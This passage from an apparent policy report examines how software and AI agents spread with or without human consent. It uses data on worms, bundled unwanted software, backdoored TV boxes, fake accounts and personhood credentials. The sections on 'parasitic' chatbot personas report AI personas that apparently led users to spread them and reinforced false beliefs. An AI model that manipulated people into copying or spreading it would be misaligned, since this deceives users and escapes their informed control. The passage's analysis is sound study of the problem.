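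## What earlier software shows about spread with and without a human action

People have passed software and links to one another for decades, and computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, have spread without anyone's consent. Researchers have measured both kinds of spread, in some cases copy by copy, and have obtained values for the reproduction number R, doubling times and how far spread goes before it stops.

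### How far recommendations travel

In *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (2012), Goel, Watts and Goldstein traced who adopted from whom on seven online services to find out whether products spread like diseases. They counted only deliberate acts as adoption, such as reposting a link or paying for phone credit. A person who adopted independently was a seed, and a seed together with everyone who adopted through it, directly or indirectly, was a cascade.

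Three of the services recorded influence directly. Yahoo! Kindness, for example, a month-long charity campaign, gave each visitor a personal link to share, so the researchers knew whose link brought in each new person. For the other four, they credited each person's adoption to the contact who had adopted first. This probably overstates influence, because friends often like the same things anyway.

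| Service | What counted as adoption | Seeds that led to nobody else | Average cascade size | Adoptions within one step of a seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Kindness | Posting about a kind act | 89% | 1.2 | 99% |
| Zync | Starting a shared video session | 73% | 1.4 | 96% |
| The Secretary Game | Playing an online game | 94% | 1.2 | 97% |
| Twitter news stories | Posting a link | 95% | 1.2 | 98% |
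| Twitter videos | Posting a link | 96% | 1.1 | 96% |
| Friend Sense | Using a Facebook quiz | 84% | 1.4 | 94% |
| Yahoo! Voice | Buying phone credit | 92% | 1.2 | 94% |

Average cascade size is 1 ÷ (1 − R), so averages of 1.1 to 1.4 people correspond to an R of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, far below the threshold of one.

Cascades for Yahoo! Voice, a paid service, were about the same size as those for Twitter posts, which were free. A price can still reduce adoption by reducing the number of seeds. The two services with the largest average cascades, Zync and Friend Sense, were more useful to people whose friends also used them. Agents that deal with other people's agents could have the same advantage.

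Seven services might have been too few to include a rare success, so *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) examined about 1.2 billion Twitter posts from July 2011 to June 2012 that linked to popular news, video, picture and petition sites. The average cascade was 1.3 posts. Only about one in 4,000 reached 100 posts, but that left almost 220,000 large cascades to study.

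A large cascade can grow in two ways. In a broadcast, one famous account posts a link and thousands of followers repost it. In viral spread, each person passes the link to a few others over many generations. To tell them apart, Goel and colleagues defined structural virality, the average distance between all pairs of people in a cascade:

ν = [1 ÷ n(n − 1)] × Σ d(i, j)

Here n is the number of people, d(i, j) is the number of steps between person i and person j along the chain of reposts, and the sum covers every ordered pair. If 100 followers repost one account's link, ν is about 2, because any two followers are two steps apart through that account. If the same 101 people instead form a single chain, ν is 34.

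For pictures and videos with at least 10,000 posts, the median virality was below 3, so most were close to pure broadcasts. Petitions had a median between 7 and 8, perhaps because few large accounts promote them. Larger cascades were hardly more viral than smaller ones. The correlation between size and virality was 0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions and about zero for pictures and videos. Some large cascades branched over many generations, but popularity depended mostly on the size of the largest broadcast.

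If people adopt agents in the same way, most adoptions will come through companies, news outlets and well-known users who reach many people at once. Rules about friends setting up agents for friends would then affect only a small share of adoptions.

The averages could still hide a rare product that spreads on its own. Goel and colleagues' 2012 paper mentions an internet chain letter that seems to have spread for hundreds of generations over more than ten years. It also mentions surveys that pay participants to recruit others, where the chains usually continue until the organisers stop them. An agent that paid its owner for each new adopter might get similarly long chains.

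### OpenClaw's growth in 2026

OpenClaw shows how fast people can adopt an agent when they want it. Peter Steinberger started the project in November 2025. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the two-month-old project had over 114,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. He called the adoption incredible, "especially given the friction involved in setting it up". By early February 2026 the project had passed 145,000 stars, according to Fortune (2026), and drawn 2 million visitors in its busiest week. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports about 388,000 stars by 26 August and calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

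A star is only a bookmark, which any account holder can add with a click. Forks, which are copies of the code in other people's accounts, take slightly more intent. *Personality Self-Replicators* reported 51,000 forks in early 2026, and GitHub listed 81,000 in August. Neither stars nor forks measure the number of running agents. Many people star programs they never install, and others install OpenClaw without a GitHub account, so the number of adopters could be higher or lower than 388,000.

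OpenClaw gained its first 145,000 stars in at most about three months, but growth then slowed, and from February to August the total doubled only about every five months. Star counts don't show who persuaded whom, and a burst of news coverage can produce the same curve as word of mouth. Fortune links some of the agent's popularity to the launch of Moltbook, which suggests that publicity drove much of the growth. Either way, the program attracted interest from hundreds of thousands of people within a year, even though a person had to choose and install it.

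### ILOVEYOU, which needed someone to open a file

Products may spread less far than computer viruses because people have to decide twice, once to adopt the product and once to pass it on. Goel, Watts and Goldstein suggested that "willful adoption and transmission may be moderating factors of epidemic spread". They contrasted products with email viruses, although one of their two examples, Code Red, was not an email virus and needed no human action. The ILOVEYOU worm is an intermediate case, because a person had to open it but did not have to decide to pass it on.

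On 4 May 2000, people in Asia, then Europe, then America began to receive emails with the subject line "ILOVEYOU", usually from someone they knew. Deleting the message was safe, but opening the attached file ran a program that damaged files on the recipient's computer and sent itself to everyone in their address book. This account comes from *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Brock, 2000), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee from the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency.

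The antivirus company F-Secure received its first report of ILOVEYOU at about 9 a.m., from Norway, and had reports from more than 20 countries by 1 p.m., according to F-Secure's *WARNING* (2000). Brock gives two reasons why ILOVEYOU multiplied much faster than Melissa, an email virus from the year before. ILOVEYOU arrived during the working week instead of at a weekend, and it sent itself to all of a person's contacts instead of the first 50. The timing mattered because a person had to open the file, which sat unopened while nobody was at their desk.

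The number of computers it reached is very uncertain. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of security incidents. Its *CERT Advisory CA-2000-04 Love Letter Worm* (2000) records reports of more than 300,000 affected systems by 2 p.m. Eastern time that day. Brock gives 420,000 by 6 p.m., and CERT/CC had reports of more than 500,000 four days later.

Other estimates were much higher. The security firm ICSA.net put the figure at more than 1 million by 9 a.m. on the first day, according to Route Fifty's *Love Bug took a bite out of agencies' e-mail systems* (2000). Nextgov's *Love bloomed amid bureacracy* (2000) reported an estimate of 47 million in one day, and Spivack's *'ILOVEYOU'* (2025) still gives more than 45 million.

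The highest figure is about 90 times CERT/CC's last count. CERT/CC at least relied on reports from particular organisations, though it must have missed computers that nobody reported. We can't calculate a doubling time from its counts, because they depend on when organisations reported infections as well as on when the worm reached each machine.

### Worms that needed nobody

The Code Red worm spread among web servers in July 2001 without anyone opening anything. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red* (2002), measured its spread by monitoring blocks of internet addresses and recording which machines tried to contact unused addresses in them. They detected more than 359,000 infected addresses in less than 14 hours on 19 July, with a peak of over 2,000 new ones a minute. The worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight, but growth was already slowing by then because vulnerable machines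 were running out.

The worm resumed on 1 August and reached about 275,000 addresses by midnight. Moore and colleagues think the total was lower this time because owners had repaired their machines in the meantime. People therefore limited the spread, even though the worm could copy itself without anyone's approval.

CodeRedII, a separate worm that August, waited a day on each new machine before spreading further. Moore and colleagues write that this delay did not keep the worm from reaching many machines, though one might expect it to. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a delay alone slows growth without stopping it.

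The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, spread among database servers on 25 January 2003. According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes, Slammer had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines. The paper gives a doubling time of 37 minutes for the Code Red worm, about 260 times as long.

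Yet Slammer probably infected fewer machines than Code Red. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same team, reports 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, about a fifth of Code Red's total. This is a lower bound, because the team's monitors could not see every infected machine. Many network operators began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

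Mirai was a botnet, a set of hijacked machines under common control, made up mainly of home routers, cameras and video recorders. It began to spread on 1 August 2016. Antonakakis, April and colleagues found in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that it infected 64,500 devices in 20 hours, initially doubling every 75 minutes. They suggest that it may have grown more slowly than Code Red because the devices had little computing power and slow connections.

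Mirai levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000 devices in September 2016. New versions then reached devices that the original could not, and Mirai peaked at about 600,000 devices in late November. By late February 2017 it had fallen to about 100,000. The rise to 600,000 shows that the limit on spread can change with the number of vulnerable devices.

Adding up the internet addresses that Mirai's traffic came from would have overstated its peak size by a factor of about 90. Antonakakis and colleagues saw 55.4 million addresses over seven months, largely because home devices keep changing addresses. They instead counted the machines active at the start of each hour.

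### What the human step cost

The table sets the cases side by side. OpenClaw's figures are for stars, so they measure interest and not installations.

| Case | Human step | Number reached | Time taken | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Choosing and installing it | 388,000 stars | About nine months | About five months (February to August) |
| ILOVEYOU | Opening a file | More than 420,000 reported, up to 47 million estimated | First day | Unknown |
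| Code Red | None | More than 359,000 | Under 14 hours | 37 minutes |
| Slammer | None | At least 75,000 | Mostly within 10 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Mirai, first wave | None | 64,500 | 20 hours | 75 minutes |

Software spreads more slowly when it has to wait for a person to act. Most people take minutes or hours to notice an email, so ILOVEYOU could never have doubled every 8.5 seconds, as the Slammer worm did. But it still reached hundreds of thousands of machines within a day, roughly as fast as Code Red and faster than Mirai, neither of which needed a human action. ILOVEYOU could spread this fast because opening a file takes only a moment and it emailed many people at once.

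People had to do much more to adopt OpenClaw. It took about nine months to collect roughly as many stars as Code Red had infected machines in under 14 hours, about 500 times as long. Requiring a human action can therefore slow spread a great deal when the action is a deliberate choice, but only a little when it is a careless click.

That time helps only if people use it to respond. During the ILOVEYOU outbreak, the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center learned of the worm at 5:45 a.m. Eastern time but didn't post its first public alert until 11 a.m. Of the 20 federal agencies that Brock's office contacted, 12 first learned of the worm from their own users, and only two from the federal centre that was supposed to warn them. The warning system was too slow even with hours available, far longer than Slammer's ten minutes.

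Requiring a human action had no obvious effect on how many machines a program reached. Even by CERT/CC's counts, ILOVEYOU, which needed a human action, reached more machines than Code Red or Slammer, which did not. Code Red spread more slowly than Slammer but reached about five times as many machines. The number of vulnerable machines seems to have mattered more than speed.

ILOVEYOU spread further than most product recommendations, which stop within a step, because the worm sent itself to new people. If each infected computer sends the file to 100 people, the number of new infections grows as long as more than 1% of them open it. People who like a product may mention it to a few friends or to nobody. An adoption requirement means that a person must accept each copy of an agent, but it doesn't limit how many people the agent can invite. If agents can send their own invitations, they could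 spread more like ILOVEYOU than like a recommendation between friends, even if every new copy has an adopter.

These cases are weak evidence about the effect of a human step because they differ in many other ways. They span 26 years, during which the number of connected machines grew enormously. ILOVEYOU ran on Windows computers, Code Red on web servers, Slammer on database servers and Mirai on household devices, so the maximum number of machines each could infect was different. ILOVEYOU's total is also too uncertain to compare precisely with the others.

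The cases are also famous because they spread, so comparing the most successful program in each group gives little evidence of how a human step affects a typical program. According to the FBI centre's figures in Brock's testimony, the antivirus industry had identified more than 53,000 viruses by May 2000 and was finding 20 to 30 new ones a day. Most were relatively harmless or failed against existing antivirus software. Moore, Shannon and Brown also list several worms from 1988 to 2001 that needed no human action but spread only to a limited extent.

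Comparing agencies within the ILOVEYOU outbreak avoids some of these problems, since the program and the day were the same. Many infected emails arrived at the Department of Justice, the Department of Commerce and a bureau of the Treasury, but users opened few of them because they were suspicious of unexpected messages. Justice estimated that it spent 98 hours on cleanup, while the Department of Labor spent more than 2,800, including contractors' time.

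This suggests that wary people can limit how far a program spreads as well as how fast, but the departments differed in more than their users' caution. Seven of the 20 agencies escaped widespread infection, which Brock attributes largely to their use of email software other than Microsoft Outlook.

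## When people adopt software without an informed choice

The people who opened the ILOVEYOU file did not agree to run a worm, but they would all have counted as adopters under a rule that required only a human action.

### Four conditions for consent

A person's action should count as valid consent to an agent only if the consent is informed, voluntary, specific and revocable. It is informed if she knows that an agent will run, who controls it and roughly what it will do. It is voluntary if she could have refused and nobody deceived or pressured her. It is specific if it covers only this agent or a stated number of agents. It is revocable if she can stop the agent later, which requires knowing that it is there.

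The table applies these conditions to five cases.

| Case | Action on record | Informed | Voluntary | Specific | Revocable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer reads the terms and agrees | Purchase | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she can uninstall it |
| An update switches an agent on by default | Purchase of the device | Often not | Only if she hears of it | No | Yes, once she finds the setting |
| An installer adds an agent to another program | One click | Rarely | Partly | No | Sometimes, with effort |
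| A device contains hidden software | Purchase of the device | No | No | No | Only by giving up the device |
| A chatbot persuades someone to start a copy | Account or click | Disputed | Disputed | Usually | Usually |

Supporters of an adoption requirement presumably have in mind people who make an informed choice to adopt an agent. Adoption without that choice can look almost the same in the figures. Suppose a phone maker's update switches on an agent for 50 million customers, and 2 million of them find the setting and turn it off. The maker can point out that the other 48 million bought the phone and accepted its terms. Acceptance in the growth formula would be 96%, although most of those 48 million never considered whether they wanted the agent.

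### Programs that paid to be installed

Bundling has long been a business. In a pay-per-install network, companies pay to have their programs added to the installers of more popular free software. For example, someone who downloads a video player also gets a browser toolbar. The toolbar's maker pays the network a fee, which the network shares with the player's distributor.

Thomas, Elices Crespo and colleagues, in *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (2016), studied four of the largest networks. They requested each network's current offers every hour for a year from January 2015, and ran the programs in an isolated environment to see what they did. They collected almost 450,000 offers for about 1,200 products. The networks distributed roughly 160 families of software in a typical week, and 59% of these were flagged as unwanted by at least one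 antivirus product. Many inserted advertisements into web pages or changed the browser's search engine. Others warned of supposed faults in the computer and charged $30 to $40 to fix them.

These networks sometimes asked for consent, in a sense. In one prompt that Thomas and colleagues reproduce, accepting the "Express Install" option adds eight extra programs. Other installers used opt-out dialogues, and some had no consent prompt at all. Some programs then stayed inactive for 20 days, which would have made it hard for users to connect the new advertisements with anything they had clicked.

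Google, where most of the team worked, runs Safe Browsing, a service that warns Chrome and Firefox users about harmful downloads and websites. It issued more than 60 million warnings a week about software from pay-per-install networks, about three times as many as for malware. That figure includes warnings to people who then installed nothing. But Google's clean-up tool, which people chose to run, also found tens of millions of unwanted installations over the year. Of the 15 most common families it found, the makers of 14 were paying for installs through the four networks.

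A purchase is evidence of consent only if the adopter pays, which matters for a rule that treats purchase as adoption. Software makers paid about $1.50 for an installation in the United States and around $0.10 or less in many other countries. At those rates, ten million installations would have cost between $1 million and $15 million. Every installation involved a payment, but it came from the company that wanted the program to spread.

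In *Measuring PUP Prevalence and PUP Distribution through Pay-Per-Install Services* (2016), Kotzias, Bilge and Caballero measured how common such programs were on 3.9 million Windows computers between January 2013 and July 2014. The computers' owners had agreed to share data with the security company Symantec. The researchers counted a program as potentially unwanted if it was digitally signed and at least four antivirus products flagged it. By this measure, 54% of the computers had at least one. The true share among these computers was probably higher, since the method missed unsigned programs. Symantec's customers may also differ from other computer users.

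Unlike malware, these programs needed the user's approval, which Kotzias and colleagues say people gave "consciously or not". Half of all these computers had such programs, even though several antivirus companies considered them undesirable. Most of the owners probably didn't want them and had clicked through a prompt while installing something else.

Kotzias and colleagues also traced which program had downloaded which, and found that other unwanted programs were responsible for 65% of the downloads. They counted pay-per-install installers as unwanted programs, so part of the 65% comes from people running an installer that then downloaded what they had just accepted. The rest could include long series of programs that followed from one approval, as with Alice's agent, whose copies each inherited her permission.

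Unwanted software also reaches phones. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020) examined 12 million Android devices over four months in 2019 and found that between 10% and 24% of them encountered at least one unwanted app. This doesn't show that the problem had shrunk since 2014, because the study covered a different kind of device and counted encounters with unwanted apps rather than installations.

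### OpenClaw arrives with another program

In February 2026, an unauthorised release of Cline, an AI coding tool, also installed OpenClaw, which users had not asked for. Cline distributes its command-line version through npm, a public registry of software packages. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), someone used a compromised publishing credential to upload the unauthorised version at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. It differed from the previous release only in an added instruction to install OpenClaw. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later.

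Cline's maintainers described OpenClaw as a legitimate project that posed no security risk, but said its installation "was not authorized or intended". They judged the effect on users as low but treated the loss of the credential as serious. GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) also rates the severity as low. A researcher had reported the underlying weakness on 1 January, but Cline did not act until the researcher made it public on 9 February, and then deleted the wrong credential.

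Neither Cline nor the advisory gives the number of people affected. There may have been no running agents, because the added instruction installed OpenClaw but did not start an agent. Everyone affected had chosen to install something, and a count of OpenClaw downloads would have made them look like adopters. They met none of the four conditions until Cline told them what to look for, after which they could at least remove OpenClaw.

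### Devices that came with malware

Many victims of the BADBOX 2.0 botnet unknowingly became part of it through devices they had bought. HUMAN Security's *BADBOX 2.0 Targets Consumer Devices with Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2025) describes a backdoor, a hidden means of remote access, on cheap off-brand Android devices such as TV boxes, tablets and projectors. Some devices had the backdoor when they left the seller, and others downloaded it when the owner first switched them on. Still others got it from apps that people downloaded from unofficial stores.

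The people who controlled the backdoor could load any software they chose. They used it to display advertisements in hidden windows and to sell other people access to the owners' internet connections. The apps that carried the backdoor also performed their stated functions, such as screen casting, so owners had little reason to suspect anything.

The original BADBOX, which HUMAN Security exposed in 2023, had about 74,000 devices. In March 2025, the company reported that its successor had more than 1 million, with traffic from 222 countries and territories and over a third of the devices in Brazil. HUMAN Security sells protection against this kind of fraud, so it benefits from publicity about it, but the FBI also reported millions of devices that June. Zorz (2026), in *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet*, gives a figure of more than 10 million.

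A high price would not have protected buyers. Krebs (2025), in *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?*, examined Superbox, a streaming device that costs about $400 and was sold at retailers including Best Buy and Walmart. Security experts told him that it requires software that makes the buyer's home network relay strangers' internet traffic, often for fraud. Someone spending that much has probably thought about the purchase, but as a way to watch television rather than as a decision to share an internet connection. EFF, a digital rights organisation, warns that owners of BADBOX devices may also get into trouble with the authorities for what others do through their connections.

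If sellers enforced an adoption requirement, it would depend on their honesty. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) reports that Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million set-top boxes in the autumn of 2026. Google concluded with high confidence that the manufacturer, Videostrong, had built the boxes' backdoor itself and sold access to criminals. A rule that relied on such a company to ask for consent would produce an accurate purchase record for every box, but those records would not show whether buyers knew about the backdoor.

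### Personas that users helped to spread

Persuasion is harder to judge than hidden software because someone persuaded by a chatbot to start a copy knows she is doing it. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) described chatbot personas that seemed to spread with their users' help. From about April 2025, many ChatGPT users reported that their chatbot had "awakened" and become self-aware. Some began posting their chatbot's writings online, often about spirals and recursion, and many argued for AI rights.

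Users also posted text for bringing out more personas. Lopez uses "seed" for a short prompt that elicits a similar character, and "spore" for a longer record that lets one particular character reappear. A spore serves much the same purpose as an agent's identity files. Anyone who loads a spore has opened an account with the chatbot's provider and started the conversation herself, so the new copy has an adopter by almost any definition.

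Lopez manually read through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of possible accounts, mainly on Reddit, and pieced together a typical course of events. The vast majority of the cases she found began with GPT-4o, the model many ChatGPT users had at the time. She also tried a few seeds on its successor, and about half produced the kind of persona she was looking for.

Public posts can show that something happened, but they are a poor guide to how often, because they leave out everyone who had such conversations privately or lost interest. Lopez gives no count of cases. She lists heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but this is only an impression because she had no comparison group. She also found few transcripts of the conversations, so in most cases nobody can tell whether the user or the chatbot first suggested spreading the persona. Lopez writes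 that what she was looking at "is still not clear".

The blogger nostalgebraist, commenting on the essay, objected to the word "parasitic". He argued that users who believed they were helping conscious beings in distress would naturally post strange texts for them, and that doing so was at worst misguided altruism. He also noted that a parasite's host doesn't usually volunteer. He compared the essay to an account of Christianity that treats scripture as a text that infects its readers and never mentions what Christians believe.

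Lopez replied that a host's consent doesn't affect whether a persona behaves like a parasite. An adoption requirement depends on consent, though, even if Lopez may be right about parasites. Nostalgebraist's point shows that many of these users were probably acting voluntarily, but not that they were informed, because the chatbot may have supplied or reinforced the belief they acted on. Lopez thinks chatbots also inflated users' sense of their own importance, while another commenter suspected that the chatbots mostly strengthened what was already there.

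For some people, it is doubtful that adoption was even voluntary. One commenter who had set out to study the personas describes falling into an altered state from April to about late June 2025, with grandiose delusions and greater suggestibility. This is one person's self-report, but if it is accurate, the commenter could have closed the chat at any time but was poorly able to decide to. Other users did stop, and according to Lopez this happened most often after the chatbot told them too blatant a lie.

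Another objection is that the personas had no aims, so they weren't trying to persuade anyone. A commenter on a later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, argued that the model had learned to produce vaguely spiritual text because some users rewarded it. The commenter's best evidence was that new cases seemed to stop appearing at scale once GPT-4o was gone. Personas with aims and the means to move between models should have continued on other models.

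*Persona Parasitology* argues that a pattern of information is what spreads, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A pattern that leads people to post it will become more common than one that doesn't, even if the persona sincerely wants only company. A friendly persona is therefore weak evidence that the pattern behind it is harmless.

This reply depends on the patterns copying themselves with variations and competing, which another commenter doubted. As a test, the essay predicts that if selection is strong, distinct strains should appear within about a year, some suited to public posting and others to long private relationships. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against the theory. If new cases did end with GPT-4o, however, selection had only a few months to work.

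The dispute over the chatbot's aims matters less for consent, since a person who starts a copy because of a false belief is equally misinformed whether or not the chatbot meant to mislead her.

In 2026, researchers tested whether one of these personas could move to other models if it had more help. They took an "awakened" persona from online communities and trained a version of GPT-4o to support it. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the persona then specified what a successor should preserve, and the researchers used the resulting 50 conversations to train an ordinary GPT-4o and the open-weight model Llama 3.3. They then showed the original persona pairs of answers, one its own and one from a successor, and asked it to pick its own. It was right 29 times out of 50 against the new GPT-4o and 26 times out of 50 against Llama. Neither result was statistically better than guessing.

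The successors had the persona's written instructions during this test. The original told itself apart from the new GPT-4o in 49 of 50 pairs when the latter lacked those instructions. When an ordinary GPT-4o had the instructions but none of the training, the original mistook it for itself 39 times out of 50. The instructions seem to explain much of the successors' resemblance to the original, or else the persona was a poor judge of its own identity.

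### What clicks and payments measure

An adoption requirement that counts clicks or payments measures consent poorly. People who accepted eight programs with one click were usually trying to install a ninth, and people who bought a television box infected with BADBOX were paying for the box. Payment is better evidence of consent than a click when the buyer pays for the agent separately. When the agent comes with another product, even a $400 payment is no evidence of what the buyer thinks of the agent.

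Requiring human adoption for every copy can still limit the number of copies, even when people don't make an informed choice. The makers of BADBOX devices could not preinstall a backdoor on more boxes than they sold. If every agent needed its own click, a prompt with eight offers would become eight prompts, and some people would stop after the first. But the limit would be weak, because a company that gains more than $1.50 from each copy can afford to pay others to get people to click.

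Asking again later would be a better check on consent. People could receive a notice a week after installation explaining that an agent is running, who controls it and how to remove it. Those who then kept the agent would come much closer to meeting the four conditions. Someone other than the seller, such as the company that runs the model, would have to send the notice, since a firm like Videostrong would not. Such notices would help with defaults, bundles and some hidden software.

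Requiring human adoption would do little about persuasion, because people attached to a persona would choose to keep it. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, many users who were attached to it grieved as if for a friend, and a public campaign brought the model back within days.

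## Whether account creation ties each copy to a person

Account creation is the easiest form of adoption for a provider to check, because the provider's records show which account started each copy. But one person can open hundreds of accounts, and a program can fill in a sign-up form, so the records don't show how many people are behind the accounts. The figure of 88 registered agents per owner on Moltbook, for example, is right only if every owner account belonged to a different person.

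### One party that appears as many

In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term in the context of peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers share storage or calculations without a central server. Such a system might keep a file on several computers in case one fails or cheats, but this gives no protection if they are really one computer.

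A computer in such a network receives only messages and must determine whether two senders are different. It could rely on a trusted authority, its own tests or other members vouching for the senders. Douceur proved that without a trusted authority, the other two methods fail except under unrealistic conditions.

A test can show that two senders are distinct only if it sets a task that one sender couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. If the puzzle is easy enough for an old laptop, someone with a thousand times the laptop's computing power can pass as a thousand members. The tests also have to happen simultaneously. Otherwise one computer can reuse its resources to pass any number of times under different names. A website that sets a puzzle at sign-up has this problem, because people open accounts at different times.

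Relying on existing members to vouch for newcomers is no safer. Suppose a network admits any newcomer that ten members vouch for. A party that already controls ten identities can vouch for an unlimited number of new ones. Even a party with a single weak computer can gain extra identities if members don't coordinate their tests of newcomers. Among 1,000 honest members, it could present a different identity to each of 100 groups of ten and end up with 100 identities.

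Douceur's proof concerns computers, but websites have the same difficulty with people. Mohaisen and Kim (2013), in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, sort the defences into trusted certification, tests of resources and methods based on social networks. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that only trusted certification could eliminate the problem. But Douceur gave no method for ensuring that the authority issues one identity to each party. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, which is expensive in a large system. The authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities.

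Some systems depend on such an authority without acknowledging it. One system Douceur cites identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on ICANN, which oversees how those addresses are allocated. Websites that ask for a phone number similarly rely on phone companies, but these companies make money by selling numbers and have little reason to limit each person to one.

### The price of a fake account

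Many platforms text new users a code to confirm that they have a working phone number. Vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of these vendors' daily prices across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the researchers identified 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most traffic and used four at a time to calculate the index. Over the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. Prices also varied by platform, from $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp.

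These are asking prices, and some of the verifications don't work. The researchers' attempts to verify US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. If a buyer also paid for the failures, a $0.26 verification that worked 21% of the time would cost about $1.24 per working account. At those rates, 100,000 US accounts would cost between $26,000 and $124,000. A very large order might cost more, since prices respond to demand. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp.

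The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules on photo ID. Regulation can therefore make fake accounts more expensive, but if a platform accepts numbers from every country, buyers can use numbers from the cheapest one. In 2025, after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors stopped selling verifications registered there, but those based in Russia kept selling verifications for other countries.

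### Free cloud accounts

Running many agents takes computing power, and cloud companies have long given away small amounts of it to attract customers. In October 2022, the security company Sysdig described a group that used free accounts to mine cryptocurrency. TechRadar's *Free cloud dev accounts are being abused for crypto mining* lists about 2,000 accounts on Heroku, which runs customers' programs on its servers, and about 900 on Buddy, a similar service.

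That was a small part of the operation. In January 2023, Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* reported that the same group had created more than 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them on Heroku. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the group's activity to August 2019. At its peak in November 2022, the group was opening three to five GitHub accounts every minute, which would be 4,300 to 7,200 a day if sustained.

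The group opened these 130,000 accounts over several years, and each gave access to only a little computing power, so the group was not necessarily running 130,000 programs at once. But under a rule that treated each account as a separate adopter, the group would have counted as 130,000 people.

The providers paid for the computing. Some accounts also had unpaid bills, and one of the largest that Unit 42 found was $190. Honest users also lost free services. In August 2022, Heroku announced that it would end its free plans that November because its staff were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse. Its cheapest plan for running programs would then cost $7 a month. Heroku didn't blame any particular group, and its announcement came before Sysdig's report. Cloud Security Alliance's *The discovery of a massive cryptomining operation leveraging GitHub Actions* says that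 such abuse had already led many providers to change their free trials.

Charging $7 a month discourages people from opening accounts they don't need. It also makes things harder for students, many of whom had first put a program online through Heroku. The company promised a separate programme for students and non-profits.

### Fraudulent and resold access to AI models

For agents that use a hosted model, the most important account is the one with the company that runs the model. Here too, one organisation can control thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies were training their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation.

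MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and served both the AI companies and unrelated customers.

When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. Closing an account stops an agent only until its operator switches to another, which is a problem for withdrawal as well as for counting adopters.

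Anthropic has an interest in how people see the matter because it competes with these companies and supports US export controls, which it says their campaigns undermine. But Just Security reports that OpenAI also told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions.

The accounts did help Anthropic investigate. It traced some of them to particular researchers at DeepSeek and detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active. An account with a false name can therefore still help a provider find its operator, though perhaps only after millions of exchanges.

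Criminals also use resold access. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC said attackers' costs had fallen largely because of hacking software used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection programs use to send requests to a model.

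An attacker can avoid having an account with the model's developer by running an open-weight model or going through a reseller. With a reseller, the developer does have an account on record, but it belongs to the reseller rather than the person whose agent is running.

### A credential for each person

Douceur's solution was a trusted authority that gives each party one identity. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, apply this idea to people by proposing a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. They argue that the checks websites use now are becoming inadequate, because AI systems can solve the puzzles and fake a selfie with an ID card, and phone numbers and email addresses are too easy to get in bulk.

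A person first enrols with an issuer, such as a government that offers one credential to everyone with a tax number. The issuer checks that she is a real person and that it has not already given her a credential. At some point the check depends on something physical, such as a passport she once had to apply for in person, because an AI system cannot convincingly pass as a person offline.

She keeps the credential on her own device. When she opens an account with a company that runs agents, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that she has a valid credential without revealing it. The company knows her only by a pseudonym specific to its service. If she tries to sign up again with the same credential, the company can tell and refuse. Other companies know her by other pseudonyms. The issuer and the companies can't connect her activity across services, even if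 they share their records.

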